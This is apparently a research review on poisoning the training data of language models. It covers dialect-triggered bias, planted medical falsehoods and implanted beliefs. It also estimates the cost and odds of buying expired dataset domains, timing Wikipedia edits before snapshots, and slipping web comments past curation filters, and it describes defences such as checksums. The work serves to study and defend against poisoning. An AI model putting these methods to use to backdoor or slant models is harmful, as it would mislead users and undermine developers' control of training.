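In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested whether a social group's way of writing could act as a trigger, an idea that Souly and colleagues had raised but not tested. They paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with answers that expressed racist stereotypes, and mixed these pairs into ordinary fine-tuning examples. A program then rated how toxic the models' answers were to prompts in that dialect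 and to the same prompts in standard American English.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 clean examples and about 40 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 1%, gave markedly more toxic answers to prompts in the dialect, while its answers to standard English changed comparatively little. The effect was larger in a 3-billion-parameter model. People who write in the dialect would get the more toxic answers without knowing any secret string, and a developer who tested only in standard English could miss the problem.

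Abbas and colleagues' experiment shows that a trigger can be a feature of everyday writing, which matters for political uses. But the dialect used as the trigger may have been uncommon in the clean fine-tuning data, so there could have been few clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones.

Abbas and colleagues also describe PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests in which poisoned human ratings made models mention a chosen brand or political figure. Small amounts of poison also had a measurable effect in these tests. Making a model mention a politician is a weaker result than changing the opinions it expresses, since a model can mention a politician without taking that politician's side.

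### Whether familiarity protects a subject

If text already in the corpus weakens the effect of poisoned documents, false claims about well-covered subjects should be harder to plant. Medicine is a useful test because some conditions appear constantly in training text and some drugs hardly appear at all.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a widely used training dataset. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. This is more serious than a preference for one car maker, because the many correct statements in medical text should have counteracted the false ones.

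The study's supplementary material lists how often each medical term occurs in the Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and names of specific medications were among the rarest. Most of the mentions came from PubMed, a database of medical research. If rarely mentioned topics are easier to poison, the same number of false articles should change answers about a rarely mentioned drug more than answers about depression. Comparing the two with different numbers of false articles would test this directly.

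Alber and colleagues also developed an algorithm that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The algorithm can detect a false medical claim regardless of how the model learned it, but it wouldn't help with a border dispute, because there is no agreed answer to store in the graph.

Further evidence comes from synthetic-document fine-tuning, in which a developer has one language model generate documents that assume a chosen claim is true, then fine-tunes another model on them. AI safety researchers use the method to study how models behave when they treat something false as true. Researchers reported in 2025 that it implanted all but the most implausible claims. This suggests that a model's existing knowledge gives some protection, but only against claims that conflict with much of it.

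A model might repeat a planted claim when asked about it directly but not use it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a way to measure how deeply a model holds an implanted fact. They found that synthetic-document fine-tuning often, but not always, produced what they call genuine belief. Direct questions alone, such as Graf and colleagues' choice between two answers, can't distinguish a deep belief from a shallow one.

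*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to examine whether a model's belief in a claim is harder to change when the model starts out confident, and whether planting one claim affects related claims. For instance, training a model on the claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 might also make it expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. For propaganda, such side effects could be more useful than the claim itself. A model that treats a disputed treaty as valid might then describe one side's troops as defenders and the other's as invaders.

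A developer using synthetic-document fine-tuning has advantages over someone planting text on the web. The developer chooses how many documents to use and trains on them together after pretraining, without a filter removing any. An outsider's pages would be scattered among trillions of tokens, probably along with pages that contradict them. Fine-tuning on ordinary prose can change what a model treats as true, but the number of documents it takes is not an estimate of how many an outsider would need to plant on the web.

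It is still reasonable to guess that familiarity with a political subject helps protect a model from poisoning. The insult that Wan and colleagues turned into praise and the medical claims suggest that this protection is limited. So does Zhang and colleagues' planted error about Mont Blanc and Mount Everest, which web pages must contradict many thousands of times. None of these experiments planted the same number of texts about common and obscure subjects and compared the results, so they don't show whether an outsider would need more texts to shift a model's outputs on abortion than on a little-known fishing dispute.

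### A claim, a topic and a general leaning

"Political manipulation" can refer to three targets that differ greatly in scope. The narrowest is a single claim, such as that a certain island belonged to one country before 1900. Changing a model's treatment of a whole topic is harder, because its answers about the island's history, legal status, residents and latest naval incident would all have to lean the same way. A change in general leaning would also affect subjects that the planted text never mentions. For example, a model poisoned with articles about taxes would also become more conservative on policing or immigration.

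Most of the pretraining evidence concerns single claims. Zhang and colleagues tested each planted comparison with new wordings of it. Graf and colleagues went slightly further by including new reasons for preferring a company in their test texts. A model that had learned only that Citroën offers comfortable seats would not necessarily favour it for electric cars. But every test still compared the same two companies and in effect had the same answer. No test covered, for instance, whether France should subsidise Citroën.

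The evidence that poisoning can slant a model's outputs on a whole topic comes from fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues' models became hostile to Biden in general, and Abbas and colleagues' models became more toxic towards users of a dialect across many prompts. Both effects took a hundred poisoned examples or fewer, in small datasets that the researchers controlled. No one has tested how many web pages would produce a comparable slant in pretraining.

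The most relevant experiment on general political leaning is in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*. The researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a separate task that measured gender bias. The political shift shrank as the tests moved further from the training conversations, but it still affected the gender bias task.

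A general political leaning is therefore possible in principle, but it weakens on topics less related to the text that produced it. An outsider who wanted to shift a model's answers on policing would probably have more success planting text about policing than text about taxes. Shifting the model's general leaning would then require planting text on many separate topics, each with its own competing text.

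The documents a model is trained on before post-training can also affect what it learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated documents that discussed a model specification, a statement of how the model should behave. This training came after pretraining and before the fine-tuning that teaches a model its values. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

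Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference, but Li and colleagues' result raises the possibility that earlier text could change the effect of fine-tuning. If web text could do this, testing the base model might not reveal the problem, because the leaning would appear only once post-training had begun. However, Li and colleagues had a developer's control over training. They chose the documents, trained on them as a separate stage, and could match their content to the later fine-tuning. An outsider can do none of this, and a few thousand comments scattered through pretraining might have no such effect.

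Repeating Graf and colleagues' experiment with a real territorial dispute would fill much of the gap. The planted texts could cover the dispute's history but omit its legal status, and the test could ask about both. Varying the amount of clean text on the dispute separately from the rest of the corpus would show whether competing text raises the number of poisoned documents needed. Predicting how commercial assistants would behave would also require testing models well above 1.3 billion parameters, because the planted preference had almost disappeared from the largest models Graf and colleagues fine-tuned.

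## Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Most of the experiments on backdoors and slanted preferences started with the poisoned text already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get it there. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content at a web address listed in a dataset after the dataset's makers have looked at it, for instance by buying its expired domain. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a source such as Wikipedia just before someone copies it, so the copy keeps the edit even if volunteers later remove it from the source. Buying domains mainly threatens image datasets, while timed edits threaten text.

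### Datasets that are lists of addresses

The makers of a dataset sometimes can't distribute the data itself because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes, so its makers published only the captions and the images' web addresses. Anyone training a model on LAION-5B runs a program that downloads each image from the site that hosts it, perhaps years after the makers last checked it.

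The owner of a website leases its domain name for a year or so at a time. If the owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and every address on the site. If a dataset lists 5,000 images on a lapsed domain, whoever buys the domain decides what later downloaders receive in place of those images, and doesn't need to know when they will download them. The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list. Criminals had already used expired domains for other purposes, such as taking over the old addresses of closed banks to spread malware or steal data.

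### What $60 could buy

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. They used two data centres to look up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar (a company that sells domain names) was offering the expired domain, leaving out names held by speculators. They ranked the available domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset a given budget would buy.

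For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. The table shows what larger budgets would have bought. The $10,000 figures come from the first version of *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and use 2022 prices. The $1,000 figures come from the version accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and use 2023 prices. The last three columns are minimums.

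| Dataset | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Buyable for $10,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 10 |
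| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 0.15% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 0.23% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 0.48% | 15 |

The three face datasets at the bottom pair photographs with the names of the people in them, and the other seven pair web images with captions. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire, but new ones are exposed too. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, at least 0.15% of them were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $10,000.

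Spending more on expired domains brings diminishing returns. In LAION-400M, $60 would have bought domains hosting about 41,000 images, $1,000 about 204,000 and $10,000 about 245,000. A few cheap domains host a great many images, and the rest cost far more per image.

### Testing the method without poisoning anyone

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the team bought six domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded the requests they received. Their server answered every image request with the standard "not found" error, so a downloader's software would skip the image. The home page of each domain explained the study and offered to return the name to its former owner.

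The team's domains received about 15 million requests each month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on these domains, including some from all six, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict measure, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times in six months. In a talk about the work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said that anyone who had downloaded one of them in that time had trusted him not to poison it.

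The team also looked for signs that someone had done this before by searching CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M; it belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a sample of that dataset's changed domains by hand.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing only images on domains that they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model to match pictures with captions. In one attack, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained a word such as "apple" with a single unrelated picture, so that the model would label that picture an apple. This worked for 60% of the pictures they tried. In the second attack, they put a harmless picture in place of 1,000 images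 that LAION's labels marked as unsafe. In 90% of cases, a widely used safety filter then classified the harmless picture as indecent.

Each attack altered about 1,000 images, only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the team ran 20 attacks at once on the same model, so about 20,000 images were altered in total. The model also went through the dataset 32 times, far more often than a language model does, so 1,000 images can't be compared directly with 250 documents. A government could use the method to make filters block a photograph of a protest, but this wouldn't change what a language model writes about the protest.

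### A bought domain at the next crawl

Most corpora for language models contain the text itself rather than a list of web addresses, so someone who later buys a page's domain can't change the copy in the corpus. The exposure figures for image datasets therefore don't show how much of a text corpus an outsider could control by buying expired domains.

A dataset's exposure to split-view poisoning depends on how it reaches its users, not on the kind of model it is for. The 2024 version of the paper adds three newer datasets that are vulnerable. Two of them mix images with text, and the third is RefinedWeb, which its makers built to train the language model Falcon. Any part of a dataset that users must fetch from listed addresses is exposed, but text already in the files is not.

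A bought domain could still affect text that a crawler has yet to collect. Carlini and colleagues discuss Common Crawl, a public archive that copies web pages about once a month and supplies text for many training corpora. One crawl in autumn 2022 collected 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains. Someone who buys an expired domain that Common Crawl has visited before can put new text there without a moderator removing it, and later crawls may copy it. The buyer can also link to new pages for the crawler to follow, and so can plant more text than the old site contained. The team spent 84 cents searching ten years of Common Crawl's records for suitable domains.

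The team did not carry out this attack, and crawler visits to their own domains suggest it would be unreliable. One domain accounted for more than 90% of the recorded visits, and others they had owned since 2020 received few. Common Crawl seems to give lower priority to sites that have repeatedly failed to respond, as expired domains do. The result isn't conclusive, because the team's server returned errors, which may have reduced the crawler's visits.

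A crawler could also reach a new site, but an expired domain has the advantage that crawlers already have its address and other sites may still link to it. Its text would go through the same filters as any other page.

Those filters can help an outsider whose text passes them, because they discard so much other text. One megabyte of text, about as much as two novels, is 0.00000025% of a Common Crawl archive. If it passed the selection for CC-100, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, it would be 0.0012% of the English part or 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. The larger share would probably help a slanted account of Ethiopian politics more than a backdoor with a rare trigger, because clean text barely dilutes such a backdoor.

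### Edits that outlast their removal

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site for training data, so model developers download a snapshot, a copy of every article that Wikipedia publishes regularly. If an article contains a false sentence when it is copied, the sentence stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer deletes it from the live page ten minutes later.

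A malicious edit made at a random time would seldom be present when Wikipedia is copied. Frontrunning, which means making the edit just before the copy, is possible because the copying follows a regular, public procedure. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article to within about an hour on average. About 32% of the reverts they studied came more than an hour after the edit, so an attacker's edit would often still be there when the article was copied.

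The researchers made no edits of their own, because they considered it unethical. Instead they collected 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, identified reverts by the wording of editors' comments, and measured how long each reverted edit had lasted. They combined these times with their predictions to estimate what share of articles an attacker could alter in a single snapshot. In simplified form,

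share = average over all articles of *a* × (1 − *r*),

where *a* is 1 if the edit is certain to come before the copying and 0 if it might come too late, and *r* is the chance that a volunteer reverts it first. The result was 6.5%. It would come out at that value if, for example, the edit was certain to be in time for a fifth of the articles and survived on about a third of those.

This estimate is cautious. The formula counts an edit as a failure whenever it might have been late, and allows only one attempt per article. The team also assumed that each revert removed the edit just before it, which understates how long some bad edits lasted. Finally, the data cover only reverted edits. A plausible sentence with a political slant might last much longer than an obvious insult, or stay for good, in which case its author would not need to time it.

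The average chance that an edit ends up in a snapshot is 6.5%, so an outsider would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. The researchers say that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would probably prevent anything close to this. At the same rate, getting 250 altered articles into one snapshot would take about 3,850 edits, which Wikipedia's volunteers would probably notice. Inserting the 5,000 or so short texts that shifted the preferences of Graf and colleagues' small base models by about ten points would take about 80,000 edits. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch, or by repeating an edit after a revert.

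The attacker's edit also has to be in the snapshot that a developer uses. An edit that volunteers removed before the March 2023 copy, or one made after it, would have had no effect on Olmo 3.

Non-English editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets. The team repeated the analysis for 35 of them and found that 22 were more exposed than the English edition. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, and the timing varies less from one snapshot to the next. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia because many languages have less other text available.

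A single edit can matter if other databases draw on the snapshot. DBpedia, for instance, turns Wikipedia articles into a database that people can query for lists of facts. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a query for politicians who were gang members. One false statement in one article could add a name to that list, and the name might stay there for months, until the next update. Defaming a politician this way takes far less planted text than changing how a language model describes them.

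### How much of the training data is Wikipedia

The 6.5% estimate has led to a widely repeated figure for how much of a whole training corpus an attacker could alter. Souly and colleagues write that manipulating 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. They credit Carlini and colleagues, but the 0.27% does not come from that group's paper, which first appeared a year before the paper describing Dolma.

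The figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of the pretraining data for OLMo, the model family trained on Dolma. They put that share at 4.3% and gave no source for it:

0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028, or a little under 0.3%.

Wikipedia can't make up 4.3% of Dolma's tokens. *OLMo* (2024) lists Wikipedia's part of Dolma with the numbers 16.2, 6.2 and 3.7. These are evidently gigabytes, millions of documents and billions of tokens, since that gives a reasonable 600 tokens per article. The full title of *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens, which would make Wikipedia's share about 0.12%. Zhang and colleagues call their 100 billion tokens roughly 5% of the dataset, which implies a total of about two trillion and a Wikipedia share of about 0.19%. Multiplying these shares by 6.5% gives 0.008% to 0.012% of the corpus, so the figure of 0.27%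 is 20 to 35 times too high.

One possible explanation, though this is a guess, is that someone may have miscopied 4.3 billion tokens as 4.3%. Different ways of splitting text into tokens give different totals, so another count of the same articles could easily come to 4.3 billion. Developers often repeat Wikipedia during training, as Zhang and colleagues note, but they would have to repeat it more than 20 times to reach 4.3%.

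A much lower figure for Wikipedia's share, 0.067%, is attributed to Graf and colleagues. It is a share of documents rather than tokens in Dolma 3, the later corpus used to train Olmo 3. If Wikipedia again supplied about 6.2 million documents, Dolma 3 would contain about nine billion, which is plausible for a newer collection with more web pages. The two published shares, 4.3% and 0.067%, differ by a factor of about 64. Most of that gap comes from the error in the 4.3% figure, and the remaining factor of two or three comes from the different corpus and unit.

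A smaller error is that Souly and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe the 6.5% as a share of tokens, when Carlini and colleagues estimated a share of articles. The two would be equal only if the attacker replaced the whole text of each article. An attacker who adds one sentence to a 600-token article controls perhaps 5% of its tokens.

The correction matters most for attacks that depend on the share of poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues used the 0.27% figure to argue that their main poisoning rate of 0.1% was realistic. With the corrected share, an attacker who rewrote every Wikipedia article would control only 0.12% to 0.19% of Dolma, not far above that rate. Timed edits alone would poison about 0.01% of Dolma, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the gibberish backdoor at that rate.

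The correction makes little difference to an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents. Even 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 240 million tokens, more than 500 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. In practice, an outsider is limited by how many edits they can make before being stopped.

Wikipedia may also have more influence than its share of the training data suggests. Developers repeat it in training and sometimes filter it less than other text. Zhang and colleagues point out that the makers of the OLMo models did not remove toxic text from Wikipedia articles. Copies of articles also appear elsewhere on the web. In older models, Wikipedia's share was far higher. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, compared with 1.5% of the Pile.

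### Checksums

The simplest defence against split-view poisoning is for a dataset's makers to publish a cryptographic hash, or checksum, with each address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. A downloader's software recalculates the hash and discards any file that doesn't match. An attacker who owns the domain can serve a new image, but can't make it match the published hash.

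The method also discards images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing by a website. According to the 2024 version of the paper, 2.9 million of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. A developer who insisted on matching codes would keep a third of the original dataset.

Carlini and colleagues could download only 35% of the images in PubFig and 49% of those in FaceScrub, two older face datasets. About half of the surviving PubFig images had changed, so a check that rejected every changed image would leave about 9,800 of the original 59,000. Many of the changes in PubFig made the person hard to recognise, but a face classifier still correctly identified 88% of the changed images in FaceScrub, so the check would mostly discard useful data there.

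A perceptual hash gives similar codes to similar-looking images, so a resized image still matches the original. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its code resembles the original's, and the researchers don't consider perceptual hashing a real protection.

The paper's reviewers for the 2024 conference objected that the attack works only where a standard protection is missing, and so reveals no new weakness. The researchers replied that the protection was missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compared the problem to common software attacks that still succeed because people don't apply remedies that have been known for years.

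### Slower or shuffled snapshots

Frontrunning depends on a short and predictable gap between an edit and the copy. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole period of copying. The researchers put the average time to revert vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, the protected share of articles would be

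1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%.

However, about one bad edit in ten lasted more than a day, much longer than the average, and shuffling the order would not keep those edits out.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the 2024 version, lengthening this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Users would get the snapshot a day late, which matters little for a training corpus that takes months to prepare. Wikipedia would also have to decide whose corrections to trust, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text.

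Neither change would stop an attacker who uses new accounts to restore an edit each time a volunteer removes it. Both also rely on someone recognising the edit as malicious, which is less likely on pages with little activity, in languages with few editors, and when the edit slightly changes the emphasis of a political article.

### What maintainers have adopted

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem before publishing. The maintainers of six (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION collections) then added image checksums. The team also added a checksum option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

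These checks protect only people who use them. LAION-400M's maintainers made theirs optional because, according to the researchers, many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. FaceScrub and PubFig already had checksums, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could verify them. The three newer datasets in the 2024 version of the paper, including RefinedWeb, came out after the first version and still had no checksums.

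Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem. The 2024 version of the paper reports that the team sent its proposed defences to Wikipedia, but it doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Maintainers may have done more by 2026.

Neither kind of defence works for Common Crawl. Web pages change constantly for good reasons, so there is no trusted earlier version to compare with the current one, and no community of editors checks them. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only content that appears on many separate websites. That would make a single bought domain less useful, but an organisation that can publish the same story on hundreds of sites would meet that requirement more easily than a small newspaper with an exclusive report.

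## Web comments and the filters planted text must pass

Anyone can put text on a website they don't own by leaving a comment. If a crawler copies the page, it usually copies the comment too. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. Most copied text never gets that far, because developers first extract, filter and deduplicate it, a process called data curation.

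### From a crawled page to training text

Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 Common Crawl archives, which held 252.6 billion documents. They used a program called Resiliparse to extract the readable text from each page's HTML code, leaving out menus and similar clutter. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of extractor can substantially change which pages pass the same filters. Combining extractors produced up to 71% more tokens than DCLM-Baseline, a well-known public corpus that uses only one.

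Ettinger and colleagues then used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols, repetition or common spam phrases. They kept only the pages that a small classifier labeled as English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

Many of those were copies, because Common Crawl visits the same sites again and again. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. The team kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies, so if a site's owner deletes a poisoned comment before a later crawl, the clean version of the page may replace the poisoned one in the corpus. The team also removed long passages that recurred across the collection.

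Finally, classifiers sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored their quality. The quality classifier had learned from examples of good text that included chatbot conversations and simple explanations from Reddit. A page that resembles such text can therefore score high even if its claims are false. The final pretraining mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in 80 of those the team started with.

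Other developers follow similar steps with different tools. *CuraWeb* (2026) reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies, then to 39.1 billion with blocklists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a proprietary extractor and separate filters for different kinds of website. Strict filtering may become less common. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that pretraining is resilient to low-quality text. A developer who filtered less for that reason would let in more planted text.

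### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the inclusion probability of planted text by multiplying three others:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

The first probability is that an outsider can put text on a given page, the second is that this text appears in the extractor's output, and the third is that the page then passes the filters. Each is measured only on pages that passed the previous step.

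To estimate the first, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in their own copies of these pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through Resiliparse and the Olmo 3 filters.

| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all sampled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
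| The inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The paper's introduction gives the inclusion probability as 0.15%, but multiplying the separate figures gives 0.13%.

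At 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages tried.

Most of those attempts would fail immediately, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments. Only about 6,500 would lead to a posted comment, and each posted comment would have about a 4% chance (71.9% × 5.5%) of reaching the corpus. The figure of 190,000 therefore applies to someone who tries pages at random. An outsider who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer attempts.

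Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would exceed Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection. But the 0.13% is a chance of success, so an outsider would have to try every page in Common Crawl to poison that share of its pages this way.

### From a simulated comment to a real one

The team posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites and their readers. Instead, they posted comments to their own test installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, and checked that the comments appeared in the extracted text. The installations used default settings, which allowed anonymous comments.

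In the main simulation, each planted text replaced a comment that had already passed whatever spam filter or moderator the site used, so the planted text itself never had to pass one. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that defences not visible in a page's HTML could make the true number of vulnerable pages smaller.

A page can also display comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In a separate count, the team found 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429 of them, or 23%, let people post without an account. If outsiders could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 successes would take more than 800,000 attempts. An outsider willing to create accounts would need fewer attempts, but creating accounts gives a site another chance to detect the outsider.

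The estimate also assumes that the crawler copies the page while the comment is on it. The sampled pages came from an archive, so the crawler had already visited them, but it might not return for months, or a moderator might delete the comment first. Nobody has measured these losses. If, for example, one comment in ten got past the spam filter and stayed up until the next crawl, 250 successes would take about 65,000 attempts to comment instead of 6,500.

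The estimate may be too low because the sample includes pages in many languages, and the language filter for an English-only corpus removes most of the non-English ones, whatever the comment says. Without that filter, about 14% of pages would pass instead of 5.5%.

The page around a comment appears to matter more than the comment. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters did not penalize obvious falsehoods. One test page, with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, received a quality score about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

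### 250 comments are not 250 documents

Graf and colleagues take their target of 250 pages from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. These comments are only about 50 tokens long, so the comments on 250 pages would contain about 3% as many poisoned tokens as the original experiment used.

If the effect depends on the amount of poisoned text, matching that experiment would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus. At the estimated inclusion probability, an outsider would have to try about 6.5 million pages and post about 220,000 comments to get that many included. If the effect depends instead on how many separate times the model trains on poisoned text, 250 comments might be enough. No experiment has compared long and short poisoned documents to test which of these is true.

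A comment is also a small part of its page. Web documents in the Olmo 3 collection average about 840 tokens, so a 50-token comment would make up around 6% of an average one. The model would also learn from the article above the comment, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents were mostly gibberish.

Even comments that reached the corpus might have little effect on a finished assistant, because fine-tuning removed most of the preference that such texts had planted in Graf and colleagues' models. The estimate of 190,000 pages therefore covers only getting text into a corpus, not any political effect.

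### How much depends on the filters

The 5.5% comes from one developer's open pipeline, and companies seldom publish theirs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, show how much results vary even among public pipelines. They ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through reproductions of the pipelines behind C4, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline.

The table replaces the 5.5% with their survival rates and keeps the other HALFLIFE figures. This is only a rough guide, because their sample covered web pages in general, and pages with comments may survive at different rates.

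| Pipeline | Pages that survive | Inclusion probability for a comment | Pages tried for 250 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% | 0.37% | 67,000 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 0.21% | 120,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.5% | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.2% | 0.005% | 5 million |

The last row is especially uncertain, since 0.2% of 1,904 is about four pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that 2.1% of its original pool, measured in tokens, remains in DCLM-Baseline, which would reduce the 5 million to about 490,000. Even at that lower figure, an outsider would have to try several times as many pages with the strictest public pipeline as with the most permissive.

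Stricter filters remove more planted text mainly because they remove more text of every kind. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared poisoned texts from three published attacks, including altered film reviews and computer code, with the clean originals. In every pipeline, the two versions' survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often.

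They also tracked real text meant to disrupt AI training. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. In 2025, Common Crawl copied 53 pages from the Nepenthes developer's public maze. Those pages could have ended up in four batches of FineWeb, and the researchers searched two of them, which corresponded to 36 of the pages. They found one page, a grammatical but meaningless text that mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch". Their reproduction of the FineWeb filters had let through 3% of archived maze pages, so they would have expected to find about one of the 36.

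This is direct evidence that unwanted text can get from a public website into a released corpus. The rate roughly matches a simulation's prediction, but a single page is too little to confirm it. The maze's developer also controlled the site, while a commenter would first need to get text onto someone else's.

### Why advertisements fail

An outsider could also pay advertising networks to put text on other people's websites, but Graf and colleagues found that this text does not reach the corpus. The networks place ads on thousands of pages automatically, usually without the site owner approving each one.

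Common Crawl saves a page's HTML without running its scripts. Most advertisements load only when those scripts run, so the saved page has an empty space where the advertisement would be. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. The rest were image banners or fragments that the team could not classify.

Some crawlers run scripts, so the team downloaded 10,000 of the pages again with a program that behaves like a full browser. Most slots now filled, but about three quarters of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents do not become part of the page's own text. Only 5.6% had text in the page itself, and this was stray code and links to suggested topics generated by Google, none of it written by an advertiser.

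In HALFLIFE's terms, P(captured) is close to zero for these advertisements, so the product is close to zero no matter how many pages an outsider can pay to appear on. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own pages. Graf and colleagues excluded these articles because the site's owner chooses or approves them, which makes them harder to place in large numbers.

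### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps claims

Some developers have another language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments into pages that had already passed the quality filter. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

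| Planted text | Pages tested | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A prompt repeated after a trigger | 310 | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

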